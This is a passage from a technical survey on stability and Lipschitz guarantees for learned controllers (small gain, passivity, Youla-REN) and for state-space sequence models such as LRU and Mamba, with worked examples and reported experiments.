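A controller sends commands to a machine and measures the results, so its outputs affect its later inputs. The same happens when a language model takes the text it has just generated as input. The guarantees described so far do not cover this case, and two stable systems can become unstable when connected in a loop.

Take a machine, or plant in control engineers' language, that follows $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)$. It contracts with a rate of 0.5. The policy $u = -2x$ has no memory and a Lipschitz bound of 2. Connecting them gives

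$$x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) - 2x(t) = -1.5x(t),$$

so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 33 in 20 steps. Neither guarantee was false. Contraction compares two copies of the plant that receive the same commands, but in the loop two copies in different states receive different commands. The loop therefore needs its own proof.

### Small gain

One such proof uses only the sizes of the responses. Let $\gamma_P$ be the plant's Lipschitz bound from command to measurement, and $\gamma_K$ the controller's bound from measurement to command. Run the loop from two different starting states and let $\Delta y$ and $\Delta u$ be the differences in measurements and commands. Over any number of steps,

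$$\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma_P\|\Delta u\| + c_P, \qquad \|\Delta u\| \le \gamma_K\|\Delta y\| + c_K,$$

where the constants depend only on the starting states. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

$$(1 - \gamma_P\gamma_K)\|\Delta y\| \le c_P + \gamma_P c_K.$$

By the incremental small-gain theorem, if $\gamma_P\gamma_K$ is below 1, the total difference stays finite however long the loop runs, so the difference at each step must tend to zero.

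In the example, the plant's gain is $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and the policy's is also 2, so the product is 4. For policies of the form $u = -kx$, the theorem guarantees stability for $k$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5, but the loop is stable for $k$ between $-0.5$ and 1.5. The theorem does not account for whether a command opposes the deviation or reinforces it, so it gives no guarantee for two thirds of the positive values of $k$ for which the loop is stable.

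*Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* designs controllers to meet this theorem's condition. If the plant's gain is at most $\hat\gamma$, the designer sets the controller's gain just below $1/\hat\gamma$, and training can then minimize any cost without losing the stability guarantee. The paper uses the ordinary gain, which compares a signal with zero, so it guarantees only that the total size of the measurements and commands stays finite. This is weaker than guaranteeing that any two runs converge.

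In the paper's simulation, four wheeled robots had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. The paper reports a gain of 18.573 for the robot model, which limited the controller's gain to about 0.054. The robots succeeded, and the paper reports no appreciable loss of expressivity. But in the printed equations, a robot that receives one short push stays at its new position forever. A finite input has an infinite total effect, so this model has no finite gain. The published gain may be for a modified model. For the model as printed, the controller has no valid small-gain certificate, even though it worked in simulation. The gain bound also does not enforce collision avoidance, which was only a term in the training objective.

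According to the paper, finding an upper bound on a real plant's gain can be difficult. Simulations and recordings usually give only lower bounds, which are not enough to apply the theorem.

### Passivity

An engineer who knows the direction of the plant's response can allow much larger gains. Suppose the plant is strictly output passive, so that for any two runs

$$\sum\Delta y^\top\Delta u \ge \rho\sum|\Delta y|^2 - c,$$

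with $\rho > 0$ and a constant $c$ that depends on the starting states. Let the controller compute $r$ from $y$ and send $u = -r$. If the controller is passive too, $\sum\Delta r^\top\Delta y \ge -c'$, and therefore

$$\rho\sum|\Delta y|^2 \le c - \sum\Delta y^\top\Delta r \le c + c'.$$

The differences again have a finite total, and the condition does not involve the controller's gain. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) can have the required passivity by construction.

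The plant in the example is not passive, because it responds one step late. If the command alternates between 1 and $-1$, the state ends up alternating between $-2/3$ and $2/3$, always with the opposite sign to the current command. If the measurement already included the effect of the current command, so that $y = 0.5x + u$, the plant would be strictly output passive with $\rho = 0.5$. The policy $u = -2y$ would then shrink the state to a sixth of its value at every step. A digital controller usually can't use such a measurement, because it has to measure before it acts.

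Small gain and passivity are both special cases of a more general test. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the plant and the controller each by a quadratic constraint on differences, of the kind that a REN can satisfy. The loop is contracting and Lipschitz if both parts contract and the sum of the two quadratic expressions is negative definite.

### Giving the network only the surprises

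A different arrangement removes the limit on the gain. The controller runs a model of the plant and gives the network only the difference between the measurement and the model's prediction. Control engineers call this the Youla parameterization. Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera independently developed it for linear systems in the 1970s.

Consider a linear plant with disturbances $w$ and sensor noise $v$:

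$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t).$$

The controller maintains an estimate $\hat x$ of the state and computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat x(t+1) &= A\hat x(t) + Bu(t) + L\tilde y(t), \qquad \tilde y(t) = y(t) - C\hat x(t),\\
u(t) &= -K\hat x(t) + \tilde u(t).
\end{aligned}$$

The network $Q$ turns the surprises $\tilde y$ into the correction $\tilde u$. The engineer chooses the matrices $K$ and $L$ beforehand so that $A - BK$ and $A - LC$ are stable. Subtracting the estimate from the true state gives the estimation error $e = x - \hat x$, which obeys

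$$e(t+1) = (A - LC)e(t) + w(t) - Lv(t), \qquad \tilde y(t) = Ce(t) + v(t).$$

The command has cancelled, because the plant and the model both received it. The network's output therefore has no effect on its own later inputs, and the loop through the network is open. The plant's state follows

$$x(t+1) = (A - BK)x(t) + BKe(t) + B\tilde u(t) + w(t).$$

Two copies of the whole system that start in different states but receive the same disturbances and noise converge to each other. Their estimation errors converge exponentially because $A - LC$ is stable, so the inputs to their networks do too. The network $Q$ is contracting and Lipschitz, so the outputs of the two copies also converge. The plants' states then converge because $A - BK$ is stable. This holds for any contracting and Lipschitz $Q$, however large its gain.

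The plant from the start of the section is already stable. If the controller measures its state exactly, it can set $K = 0$ and predict $0.5x(t-1) + u(t-1)$. The surprise is then exactly the last disturbance, $w(t-1)$. A network that multiplies it by $-2$ gives

$$x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) - 2w(t-1) + w(t),$$

which still contracts with a rate of 0.5, although the same factor made the direct loop unstable. A factor of $-1000$ would be just as stable and would make every disturbance about a thousand times worse. With $-0.5$, the controller cancels each disturbance's effect after a single step. Training has to find such a value, since the structure provides only stability.

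This arrangement can also represent any controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, using some $Q$ that is itself contracting and Lipschitz. This $Q$ contains copies of that controller and the model, adds the predicted measurement back to the surprise, and subtracts the command that the base controller already supplies.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the real plant is $x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + u(t)$, but the controller still uses 0.5. Without disturbances, the surprise is now $0.1x(t-1)$. It depends on the state, and therefore on earlier commands, so the loop through the network is closed again. If the network multiplies the surprise by $-q$, then

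$$x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) - 0.1q\,x(t-1).$$

This is stable for $q$ between $-4$ and 10. At $q = 12$, the state oscillates and grows by almost 10% per step.

The small-gain condition can restore the guarantee. The gain from the command to the surprise is $0.1/(1-0.6) = 0.25$, so the loop is stable with any network whose Lipschitz bound is below 4. If the network received the raw measurement instead, its bound would have to be below 0.4, because the gain from the command to the state is 2.5. Feeding the network the surprise therefore allows a bound ten times as large here, even though the model is inaccurate.

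Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, prove a limit of this type for nonlinear plants. They assume that the plant is stable, or that an existing controller has stabilized it, and that the controller measures the full state. A network then improves performance over a finite period while the loop remains stable indefinitely, which they call performance boosting. If the model is exact, any stable network is allowed. If the gain of the model error is at most $\gamma_\Delta$ and the gain of the real plant is $\gamma_F$, the network's gain has to satisfy

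$$\gamma_Q < \frac{1}{\gamma_\Delta(\gamma_F + 1)}.$$

In the example, $\gamma_\Delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma_F = 2.5$, so the limit is about 2.9. This is below 4 because the formula also allows for errors in the model's response to the command. If the plant's true coefficient were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the limit would rise to about 33, and it grows without bound as the model error goes to zero. Applying small gain directly to the plant and controller would keep the limit low even with a perfect model.

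Stability here means that disturbances with a finite norm cause states and commands with a finite norm. A guarantee based on the sum of squares doesn't cover a steady wind, because that sum is infinite, but a guarantee based on the largest value does, and it keeps the states bounded. Neither guarantee implies that two runs under the same wind converge to each other. The limit also requires a proven upper bound on the model error.

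### Nonlinear plants with hidden states

For a nonlinear plant with an exact model and a fully measured state, the surprise is still the last disturbance, so the linear argument carries over. Barbara and colleagues show that it can fail when the controller has to estimate the state of a nonlinear plant. Their plant and observer are

$$x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), \qquad \hat x(t+1) = 0.5|\hat x(t)| + u(t),$$

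here with a reference signal of zero. Both contract, and the network is the memoryless function $u = \min(2.5 - 5\tilde y, 0)$ with $\tilde y = x - \hat x$. Without disturbances, the runs converge. With a constant disturbance of 2, a run that starts at $x = 0$ and $\hat x = -1$ settles at about $-1.4$. A run that starts at $x = -1$ and $\hat x = 0$ ends up cycling through about 6.3, $-0.9$ and $-9.3$ forever.

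The argument fails because of the absolute value. The command changes $x$ and $\hat x$ by the same amount, so in the linear case it cancelled. But the difference between $|x|$ and $|\hat x|$ depends on where the two values lie, so the command affects the next surprise.

The surprises still can't grow without limit. In the example, $|\tilde y(t+1)| \le 0.5|\tilde y(t)| + |w(t)|$, so a disturbance of 2 keeps them at or below 4 in the long run, whatever the network does. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version, which they call *d-tube contraction*. Two runs with the same known inputs and disturbances approach each other exponentially until they are within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance. The tube's width depends on the network as well as the plant, so a high-gain network can make it very wide.

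Known inputs, such as a reference signal, don't widen the tube, because the observer receives them too. Barbara and colleagues therefore recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and passing the estimates to the controller as known inputs. A designer who needs full contraction despite unknown disturbances can limit the network's gain and apply the general test to the coupled loop.

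### Experiments with the Youla-REN

A Youla-REN is a controller of this form with a REN as the network $Q$. Barbara and colleagues tested it in three simulations. Other contracting and Lipschitz models could replace the REN, and Barbara and colleagues cite *Neural Networks in the Loop*, a 2026 review by Manchester, Wang and Barbara, for an overview.

In one simulation, the training loss penalized only the size of the commands. Doing nothing would have minimized the loss but left the nonlinear plant unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the loss well below the base controller's and kept the loop stable. Because the simulation included sensor noise and disturbances, the theory gives only the weaker tube guarantee for this loop.

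Another simulation used a linear plant for which the best controllers lie close to unstable ones. Barbara and colleagues compared the Youla-REN with a REN that received the raw measurements and added its output to that of the same base controller. In ten training runs each, the Youla-REN came close to the optimal cost, while the alternative never did. Some of the alternative's policies looked stable over the training period but became unstable in longer tests.

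The last simulation balanced a 10-metre pole on a cart. The controller was not given the pole's mass, which could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, so the model was always slightly wrong. The designers therefore imposed a Lipschitz bound based on small gain. They also placed a filter before the network to allow more gain at high frequencies, where the controller has to correct the pole's angle quickly.

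The Youla-REN stayed stable over the whole range of masses. It nearly matched a time-invariant optimal controller that knew the mass. An LSTM added to the base controller performed well for most masses but became unstable for light poles. Separate tests showed what each part of the design contributed:

| Change to the Youla-REN | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear network instead of a REN | Much higher final cost |
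| No frequency filter | Higher final cost |
| Raw measurements instead of surprises | Very large loss of performance |

The published bounds and filter settings explain the last row. With them, the gain of a network that received surprises could be about 230 times as large, at every frequency, as the gain of one that received raw measurements. The small-gain condition allows this because the command affects the surprises far less than it affects the measurements.

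### Controllers that use an estimated state

Many controllers use an observer without a Youla network. The engineer designs a controller $u = K(x)$ as if the state were known and then feeds it the observer's estimate $\xi$. For linear systems, a classical result called the separation principle guarantees that this works if each part works alone. Gokhale and colleagues prove a version for nonlinear systems in continuous time. It has four conditions:

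- The plant contracts at a rate $c_K$ when the controller uses the true state.
- The observer contracts at a rate $c_O$ for all commands and measurements.
- The observer is correct, so an estimate that starts at the true state stays there.
- The command changes at most $\ell_K$ times as much as the state, and the plant's velocity at most $\ell_u$ times as much as the command.

The plant itself may be unstable. As with the earlier observers, contraction and correctness together bring the estimate to the true state, whatever the commands are. The controller then acts as if it knew the true state, apart from an error that fades exponentially. If $c_K \ne c_O$ and $x^*$ is the equilibrium, the state satisfies

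$$\|x(t) - x^*\| \le e^{-c_Kt}\|x(0) - x^*\| + \ell_u\ell_K\,\|\xi(0) - x(0)\|\,\frac{e^{-c_Ot} - e^{-c_Kt}}{c_K - c_O}.$$

With $c_K = 1$, $c_O = 2$, $\ell_u\ell_K = 10$ and an initial estimation error of 1, the second term rises to 2.5 before it fades. A faster observer with $c_O = 10$ lowers this peak to about 0.8. An initial estimation error can therefore push the plant well away from its target, which matters if the plant has a safety limit.

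The theorem guarantees that every run reaches $x^*$, but the loop need not be contracting. The bound depends on the estimation error within each run, so it can be large even when two runs start from nearby states. The theorem also assumes an exact model and no noise. Gokhale and colleagues extend it with error bounds for a plant whose parameters differ from those in the model or change over time.

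### A quadrotor in simulation and in flight

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* applies the Youla arrangement to a quadrotor. A conventional controller tracks the desired path, and a REN with 32 states and 256 neurons adds a correction to the commanded acceleration. The REN's inputs are the upcoming part of the path and the difference between the measured state and the state a model predicted one step earlier.

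The stability proof assumes an exact model, measurements of the full state and a base controller that makes the aircraft contracting. The paper notes that an inexact model would require a Lipschitz bound on the REN, but it doesn't report one. The simulated tests included air drag that the controller's model left out, so the proof does not cover them. The base controller may also no longer make the aircraft contracting when the motors reach their thrust limits.

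The table compares the controller with its base controller and with model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem at every step. The first three paths required more thrust than the motors could produce. The other two tests used 30 feasible paths each, and their average errors exclude crashes.

| Simulated test | Base controller | Predictive control | Base controller with REN |
|---|---|---|---|
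| Horizontal loop | 2.39 m | 1.77 m | 1.42 m |
| Vertical loop | 5.47 m | 1.06 m | 1.19 m |
| Figure of eight | 2.04 m | 0.84 m | 1.13 m |
| 30% more mass | 0.89 m, 7% crashed | 0.78 m, 10% crashed | 0.62 m, none crashed |
| External force of 15 N | 0.65 m, 7% crashed | 0.71 m, 27% crashed | 0.34 m, 3% crashed |

The force of 15 newtons is about twice the aircraft's weight. The REN was trained with random forces of up to 20 newtons, so we can't tell from this result how much its stable structure contributed. One crash in 30 flights doesn't contradict the theorem, because a bounded deviation can still be large enough to cause a crash. Computing a command took 0.58 milliseconds with the REN and about 3 milliseconds with predictive control.

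The researchers then flew a real quadrotor along a racing path in strong wind, without further training. It followed the path more closely than it did under the other two controllers, though the text gives no error figures. This is encouraging evidence that the method transfers to hardware, but one path cannot test a guarantee about all paths and disturbances.

A similar distinction applies to robots that learn movements from human demonstrations. A contracting network can generate a path that returns to the demonstrated movement from any starting point, while a separate controller makes the robot follow it. If the network computes each planned state from the previous one, contraction guarantees that the plan converges to the demonstrated movement, but the tracking controller needs its own guarantee. If the robot's measured position replaces the planned state at every step, the robot's motors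 and delays become part of the loop, and the network's contraction is not enough to show that the movement is stable.

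## Proving similar bounds for state-space sequence models

Contraction is easiest to prove for a recurrence that is linear in its state and uses the same coefficients at every step. State-space models such as S4 have this form, with nonlinear functions only between their layers. Mamba computes its coefficients from the input, which makes contraction and a useful Lipschitz bound much harder to prove.

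### Recurrences with fixed eigenvalues

The linear recurrent unit (LRU), which Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, is a simple example. Its state update is

$$x(t+1) = \mathrm{diag}(\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n)\,x(t) + Bu(t), \qquad \mu_j = \exp(-e^{\nu_j} + i\theta_j),$$

where the states are complex numbers and training adjusts the real numbers $\nu_j$ and $\theta_j$. Since $e^{\nu_j}$ is always positive, every eigenvalue $\mu_j$ has a magnitude below 1. For example, $\nu_j = 0$ gives 0.37 and $\nu_j = -4.6$ gives 0.99. If two copies receive the same inputs, coordinate $j$ of their difference shrinks by the factor $|\mu_j|$ at each step. The layer therefore contracts with an overshoot of 1, at a rate equal to the largest magnitude. Eigenvalues were no test for the nonlinear networks earlier, but here no activation acts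 between one state and the next.

Requiring the matrix to be diagonal loses almost no generality, because nearly every square matrix becomes diagonal in suitable complex coordinates. Changing back to the original coordinates can add overshoot but does not change the contraction rate.

Orvieto and colleagues tested six-layer networks on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for reasoning over long sequences. Removing the tanh from an ordinary recurrence raised accuracy from 43.9% to 50.4% on one task and from 69.9% to 72.2% on another. The finished LRU matched S4 and its relatives on all tasks. The exponential formula helped because it kept the layer stable during training, so the researchers could choose starting eigenvalues suited to long memory.

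The LRU also starts training with each state's input multiplied by $\sqrt{1-|\mu_j|^2}$, which lowers the gain from input to state. At $|\mu_j| = 0.99$, the gain is about 14 instead of 100, and at $|\mu_j| = 0.999$ it is about 45 instead of 1,000. Training can change the factor, so these lower gains are not guaranteed in the trained model.

Linear models without such a formula can end up unstable. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes trained forecasters whose encoders had largest eigenvalues of 1.04 to 1.06 in magnitude, and another set of models whose decoders reached 1.09 to 1.16. At 1.16, a difference can grow more than fourfold in ten steps. The errors from deliberate attacks grew with sequence length.

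Stability also simplifies learning theory. For stable models with fixed coefficients, *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* (2025) cites a bound on generalization error that does not grow with sequence length.

### Gates, normalization and depth

In the networks that Orvieto and colleagues tested, each block normalizes its input, runs a recurrence on it, passes the result through a gated linear unit, and adds the original input back through a skip connection.

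These parts act separately at each time step, so the layers form a one-way chain, which preserves contraction as in the earlier assemblies of small networks. The skip connection doesn't break this because it bypasses the whole layer rather than the state update.

The Lipschitz bound worsens much more. A gated linear unit multiplies one signal $p$ by a sigmoid of another signal $q$. A change in $q$ can therefore change the output by up to $p/4$ times that amount. If $p = 100$, a change of 0.1 in $q$ can change the output by 2.5. If $p$ is unbounded, the unit has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a proof must first bound $p$.

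Layer normalization helps to limit the size of a vector's entries. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Before the layer's learned scaling and offset, no entry of the resulting vector can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size, where $d$ is the vector's width, or about 7.9 for a width of 64. But if the original entries are nearly equal, the division magnifies tiny differences between them. In a small Mamba model, Humphries and Midgley found that normalization magnified small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 on real data, but by about 653 for an input with equal entries.

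A bound that covers every input has to use the larger figure, which compounds with depth. Suppose the rest of each layer has a gain of 1 and a skip connection adds another 1. Multiplying the bounds of six layers then gives $4.9^6 \approx 14{,}000$ with the factor from the data and $654^6 \approx 8 \times 10^{16}$ with the worst-case factor. Batch normalization avoids this problem because it applies a fixed scaling after training. The gain-bounded state-space layers of Massai and colleagues avoid it by using only parts with known Lipschitz bounds.

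### Why Mamba's cell has no uniform rate

Mamba's state matrix is diagonal, so its recurrence splits into many independent scalar recurrences. Humphries and Midgley call each one a cell and write its update as

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}, \qquad c_t = \frac{B_tu_t}{\lambda}.$$

The decay rate $\lambda > 0$ is fixed after training. The network computes the timescale $\Delta_t > 0$ and the coefficient $B_t$ from the current input, and $u_t$ is the signal that enters the cell. Each step therefore takes a weighted average of the old state and a target $c_t$, and the input determines both the target and the weights.

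Mamba computes the timescale by applying the softplus function to a number $z_t$, so $\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{z_t})$. This is always positive but can be extremely small. With $\lambda = 1$ and $z_t = -10$, the weight on the old state is 0.99995, and the old state's contribution takes about 15,000 such steps to halve.

Contraction requires a single rate $\alpha$ below 1 that holds for all input sequences. For any such $\alpha$, a sufficiently negative $z_t$ makes the weight larger than $\alpha$. If the input keeps $z_t$ that low, the difference between two copies eventually exceeds $K\alpha^t$ times its starting value for any $K$, so the cell is not contracting in the strict sense.

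Layer normalization puts a lower limit on $z_t$, so in a complete block the weight on the old state has a maximum below 1. But for one of their models, Humphries and Midgley could only prove a lower limit of about $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ on the timescale. With $\lambda = 1$, a cell at that limit would take about $5 \times 10^{20}$ steps to lose half of its state, so the contraction rate is useless.

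The missing rate also makes the cell good at remembering. An irrelevant input can produce a tiny timescale and leave the state almost unchanged, while an important one produces a large timescale and overwrites the state.

Two copies of a cell with the same inputs still never move apart, because every step multiplies the difference between their states by a number between 0 and 1. This rules out the earlier problem, where a network amplified differences by alternating between two stable matrices. If every target lies between $-M$ and $M$ and the state starts in that range, it stays there, because each new state is an average of the previous state and a target.

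*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) warns that input-dependent coefficients can make errors explode, whereas stable fixed coefficients guarantee an upper bound on the error. Errors cannot explode this way inside a cell that uses the averaging form with bounded targets, since two states between $-M$ and $M$ are at most $2M$ apart. But this bound does not shrink as the change in input gets smaller.

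A bound $\gamma$ on the whole-sequence norm would shrink with the input change, but it requires differences in the state to fade. Suppose two input sequences differ at only one step, and all later timescales are tiny. The difference in the state hardly fades, so the sum of its squares keeps growing with the sequence length. If the timescales can be arbitrarily small, no finite $\gamma$ works for all lengths. A useful bound for Mamba therefore has to limit the difference at each step.

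### Two earlier analyses

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) studies the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny differences grow. For a single cell, this exponent equals $-\lambda$ times the long-run average timescale, so it is never positive.

The proof differentiates each state with respect to the previous state while holding the timescale, $B_t$ and $C_t$ (the readout coefficient) fixed, so it covers only two copies of the model that are in different states and receive the same inputs. As stated, the theorem also covers small changes of input, but such a change alters the timescale and the target, and the proof omits these effects.

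A nonpositive exponent also doesn't imply that two copies converge, although Halloran and colleagues write that it does. If $\lambda = 1$ and the timescales are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, the exponent is zero but about 37% of the initial difference remains forever.

Halloran and colleagues tested whether Mamba tolerates lower-precision calculations by comparing it with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Using the 16-bit format FP16 changed accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia. With bfloat16, the changes were 0.48 and 0.41 points. The two were therefore about equally robust when running trained models, but Mamba did better when the researchers also fine-tuned the models in lower precision. Test accuracy is an indirect measure, though, because states can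 differ considerably without changing the chosen answer.

The 2025 version of *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* attributes this robustness to recurrent dynamics that are guaranteed to be stable. The proof supports that explanation only for errors in the state, but lower precision also perturbs the timescales.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, allow the timescale to change with the input. They treat the cell as a continuous-time linear system with fixed coefficients, sampled at irregular times. The timescale is the time between two samples. The cell contracts at the constant rate $\lambda$ in the system's internal time, but the input determines how much of that time passes at each step. They use this model to prove that bounded inputs give bounded outputs, and they provide algorithms that compute the constants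 in their bounds from trained weights.

Their bound on the effect of a changed input grows in proportion to the sequence length. It measures the change in the timescale as a difference, with $|\Delta_t - \tilde\Delta_t| \le \eta_\Delta$, where the tilde marks the second run. According to Humphries and Midgley's analysis, each step can then add up to $2M\lambda\eta_\Delta$ to the difference between the states. With $M = \lambda = 1$ and $\eta_\Delta = 0.001$, the bound reaches 2 after 1,000 steps. The states can never be more than 2 apart, so the bound adds no information from then on.

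A positive lower limit (floor) on the timescale stops this growth. For small floors, the bound levels off at about $2M\eta_\Delta$ divided by the floor, so with a floor of $10^{-21}$ the bound is too large to be much help.

### Measuring the timescale on a log scale

Humphries and Midgley removed both the growth and the need for a floor by comparing timescales as ratios. Their theorem concerns two runs of one cell that start from the same state, and it uses three numbers:

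- $\rho$ limits the change of the timescale. At every step, the two timescales differ by at most a factor of $e^\rho$, which means $|\ln\Delta_t - \ln\tilde\Delta_t| \le \rho$.
- $\eta$ is the largest difference between the two runs' targets at any step.
- $M$ limits the size of the second run's targets and of the common starting state.

The states then satisfy

$$|h_t - \tilde h_t| \le \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

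at every step, however long the sequence.

The proof begins by writing the difference $e_t = h_t - \tilde h_t$ as

$$e_t = a_te_{t-1} + (1-a_t)(c_t - \tilde c_t) + (a_t - \tilde a_t)(\tilde h_{t-1} - \tilde c_t).$$

The first term is what remains of the previous difference, the second comes from the different targets, and the third comes from the different timescales. The third term causes the linear growth in the older bound because it could add a fixed amount at each step while $a_t$ is so close to 1 that almost none of the earlier difference decays.

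Comparing ratios prevents this. The weight on the target is $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$, and this function flattens as the timescale increases. Multiplying the timescale by $e^\rho$ therefore multiplies the weight by at most $e^\rho$. It follows that

$$|a_t - \tilde a_t| \le (e^\rho - 1)(1 - a_t).$$

When a tiny timescale makes the cell forget slowly, the new error in that step is equally tiny. For example, if $\lambda\Delta_t = 0.0001$, increasing it by 10% changes the old state's weight by about 10% of the target's weight, but adding 0.01 changes the old state's weight by 99.5 times the target's weight.

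Both $\tilde h_{t-1}$ and $\tilde c_t$ lie between $-M$ and $M$, so they differ by at most $2M$. Writing $E$ for $\eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$, we get

$$|e_t| \le a_t|e_{t-1}| + (1-a_t)E.$$

The right side is an average of the old difference and $E$. A difference that starts at zero can therefore never exceed $E$.

An engineer can get $\rho$ directly from the network. With softplus, the logarithm of the timescale never changes by more than $z_t$ does, so a change of 0.1 in $z_t$ gives $\rho \le 0.1$. If the targets stay the same and $M = 1$, the bound is $2(e^{0.1} - 1) = 0.210$.

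No proof that uses only the same three numbers can improve this bound much. Humphries and Midgley construct two runs whose targets alternate between $M$ and $-M$. The first run has the larger timescale whenever the target is $M$, and the second run whenever it is $-M$. If all timescales are tiny, each state settles near a weighted average of the two targets. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $M = 1$, the first state settles near 0.05 and the second near $-0.05$, so they are almost 0.100 apart.

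In general, this construction comes arbitrarily close to a difference of $\eta + 2M\tanh(\rho/2)$, which is about half the bound when $\rho$ is small and the targets are unchanged. A numerical search over pairs of runs found no larger difference, which suggests that this value is the true worst case, but nobody has proved it. The theorem doesn't help with large changes, because once $\rho$ exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, its bound is larger than the simple limit of $2M + \eta$.

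Mamba's released code replaces the exact input term with $\Delta_tB_tu_t$. In effect, this enlarges each target by a factor that grows with the timescale, so the bound for that code requires an upper limit on the timescale, but still no lower limit. If $\lambda\Delta_t$ is at most 1, the bound in the example increases from 0.210 to about 0.50.

### Certificates for a whole block

To cover a Mamba block, Humphries and Midgley assume that each entry of its normalized input changes by at most $\delta$ at every step. They follow this change through the input projection, a short convolution and an activation to bound how much $u_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and $z_t$ can change. The cell theorem then bounds the change in each state, and further products extend this bound through the readout, the gate and the output projection. Layer normalization bounds the signals, so the certificate can be computed without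 data and covers every input.

They tested this on two small models trained on one day of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The data recorded about 4.55 million updates to the list of buy and sell orders. Each model had two Mamba blocks with 128 channels and 16 cells per channel, and predicted the price change over the next 100 updates. One model used softplus, and the other kept the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1. The second model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual price changes, so it had learned something.

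The table shows the largest change in a block's output that each method allows, divided by $\delta$, for very small $\delta$. The additive method replaces only the timescale part of the certificate.

| Model and block | Log-scale certificate | Additive, 5,000 steps | Additive with certified floor, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited timescale, first block | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 220 million |
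| Limited timescale, second block | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion | 140 million |
| Softplus, first block | 19 million | 360 billion | $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Softplus, second block | 15 million | 290 billion | $4.1 \times 10^{22}$ |

The log scale greatly improves the certificates, but they remain too loose for practical use. For the first block in the table, the certificate allows the output to change by as much as 9.3 when each normalized input changes by one millionth. At that size of input change, the certificates were between $3.06 \times 10^5$ and $3.23 \times 10^6$ times the effects found by gradient-based attacks. The attacks may have missed the worst inputs, but they are unlikely to have underestimated the effect by a factor of 300,000.

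Most of the excess comes from assuming that every signal takes its worst value at once. In each block, the gate and output projection stage added the most excess, followed by the scan (the part made up of the cells).

Humphries and Midgley also computed bounds around particular recorded input sequences, for which every timescale is known. For $\delta$ up to 0.0001, these local bounds were at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. Each holds only near its recorded sequence, so it can't support a guarantee for future inputs. Using the log scale changed the local bounds by at most 0.034%, because ratios and differences carry the same information once the timescale is known.

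Each certificate covers a single block, starting from the block's normalized input. A bound for the complete model would also have to include the normalization, which has a worst-case factor of about 653, and combine the blocks through their skip connections.

Such a bound would be useful in control. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses Mamba to predict how a plant will respond to commands. If the network has a Lipschitz bound, an existing theorem could help prove that the resulting control loop is stable. The paper outlines how to derive local bounds for the convolution, the changing timescale, the recurrence and the products between signals, but leaves the full stability analysis to future work.

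### Rounding and complex states

The log-scale theorem holds in exact arithmetic. In the model with the limited timescale, single-precision rounding errors can accumulate to about 1,100 times the error of one step. For input changes of one millionth, the possible rounding error exceeded the certified change in 49% of the cells in one block and 61% in the other. A certificate for the actual program would have to add this error. Lower precision can also round the weight on the old state to exactly 1, as with other slowly decaying states, so that the update is no longer an average.

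The theorem also doesn't cover Mamba-3, a newer version whose states are complex numbers. Its update can rotate a state as well as shrink it, which helps with tasks such as tracking parity, but the proof requires a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of $-0.99$, which corresponds to half a turn, the example cell's update becomes $h_t = -0.99h_{t-1} + 1.99c_t$. If the targets alternate between 1 and $-1$, the size of the state approaches 199. Mamba-3 uses a different formula, so the example doesn't show that its states grow like this. Two copies of the example cell still converge under the same inputs, but the argument that limited the effect of different inputs no longer works.

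### Encouraging stability with a penalty

A penalty during training can make a selective model better behaved, but this does not guarantee a bound. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) base their penalty on passivity, an energy condition. The input both drives the state and selects the coefficients, and they treat these two roles separately. They prove that, in continuous time, the effect of the initial state decays exponentially if the system loses energy fast enough whichever coefficients the input selects.

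For Mamba, they turn passivity into a matrix inequality for a single step. During training, they check the inequality on sampled coefficients and penalize violations. The inequality uses a matrix $P$ to measure the energy in the state, much as a metric measures distance. Training a diagonal $P$ along with the model worked better than fixing $P = I$ in all 28 comparisons.

Those comparisons used seven forecasting datasets with four forecast lengths each. The penalty reduced the average violation by about 92%, while the mean squared error on clean data rose by less than 0.018%. When the researchers added noise, spikes or gaps to the inputs, the penalty improved the model's internal measures of passivity and state size but did not make its forecasts more accurate.

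Zubić and Scaramuzza state that the result does not certify the whole network. As with other penalties, some violations remained, and the samples can miss inputs that cause larger ones. The inequality also leaves out normalization, skip connections and the part of the forecaster that sets how much it relies on Mamba.

### Restoring a fixed rate

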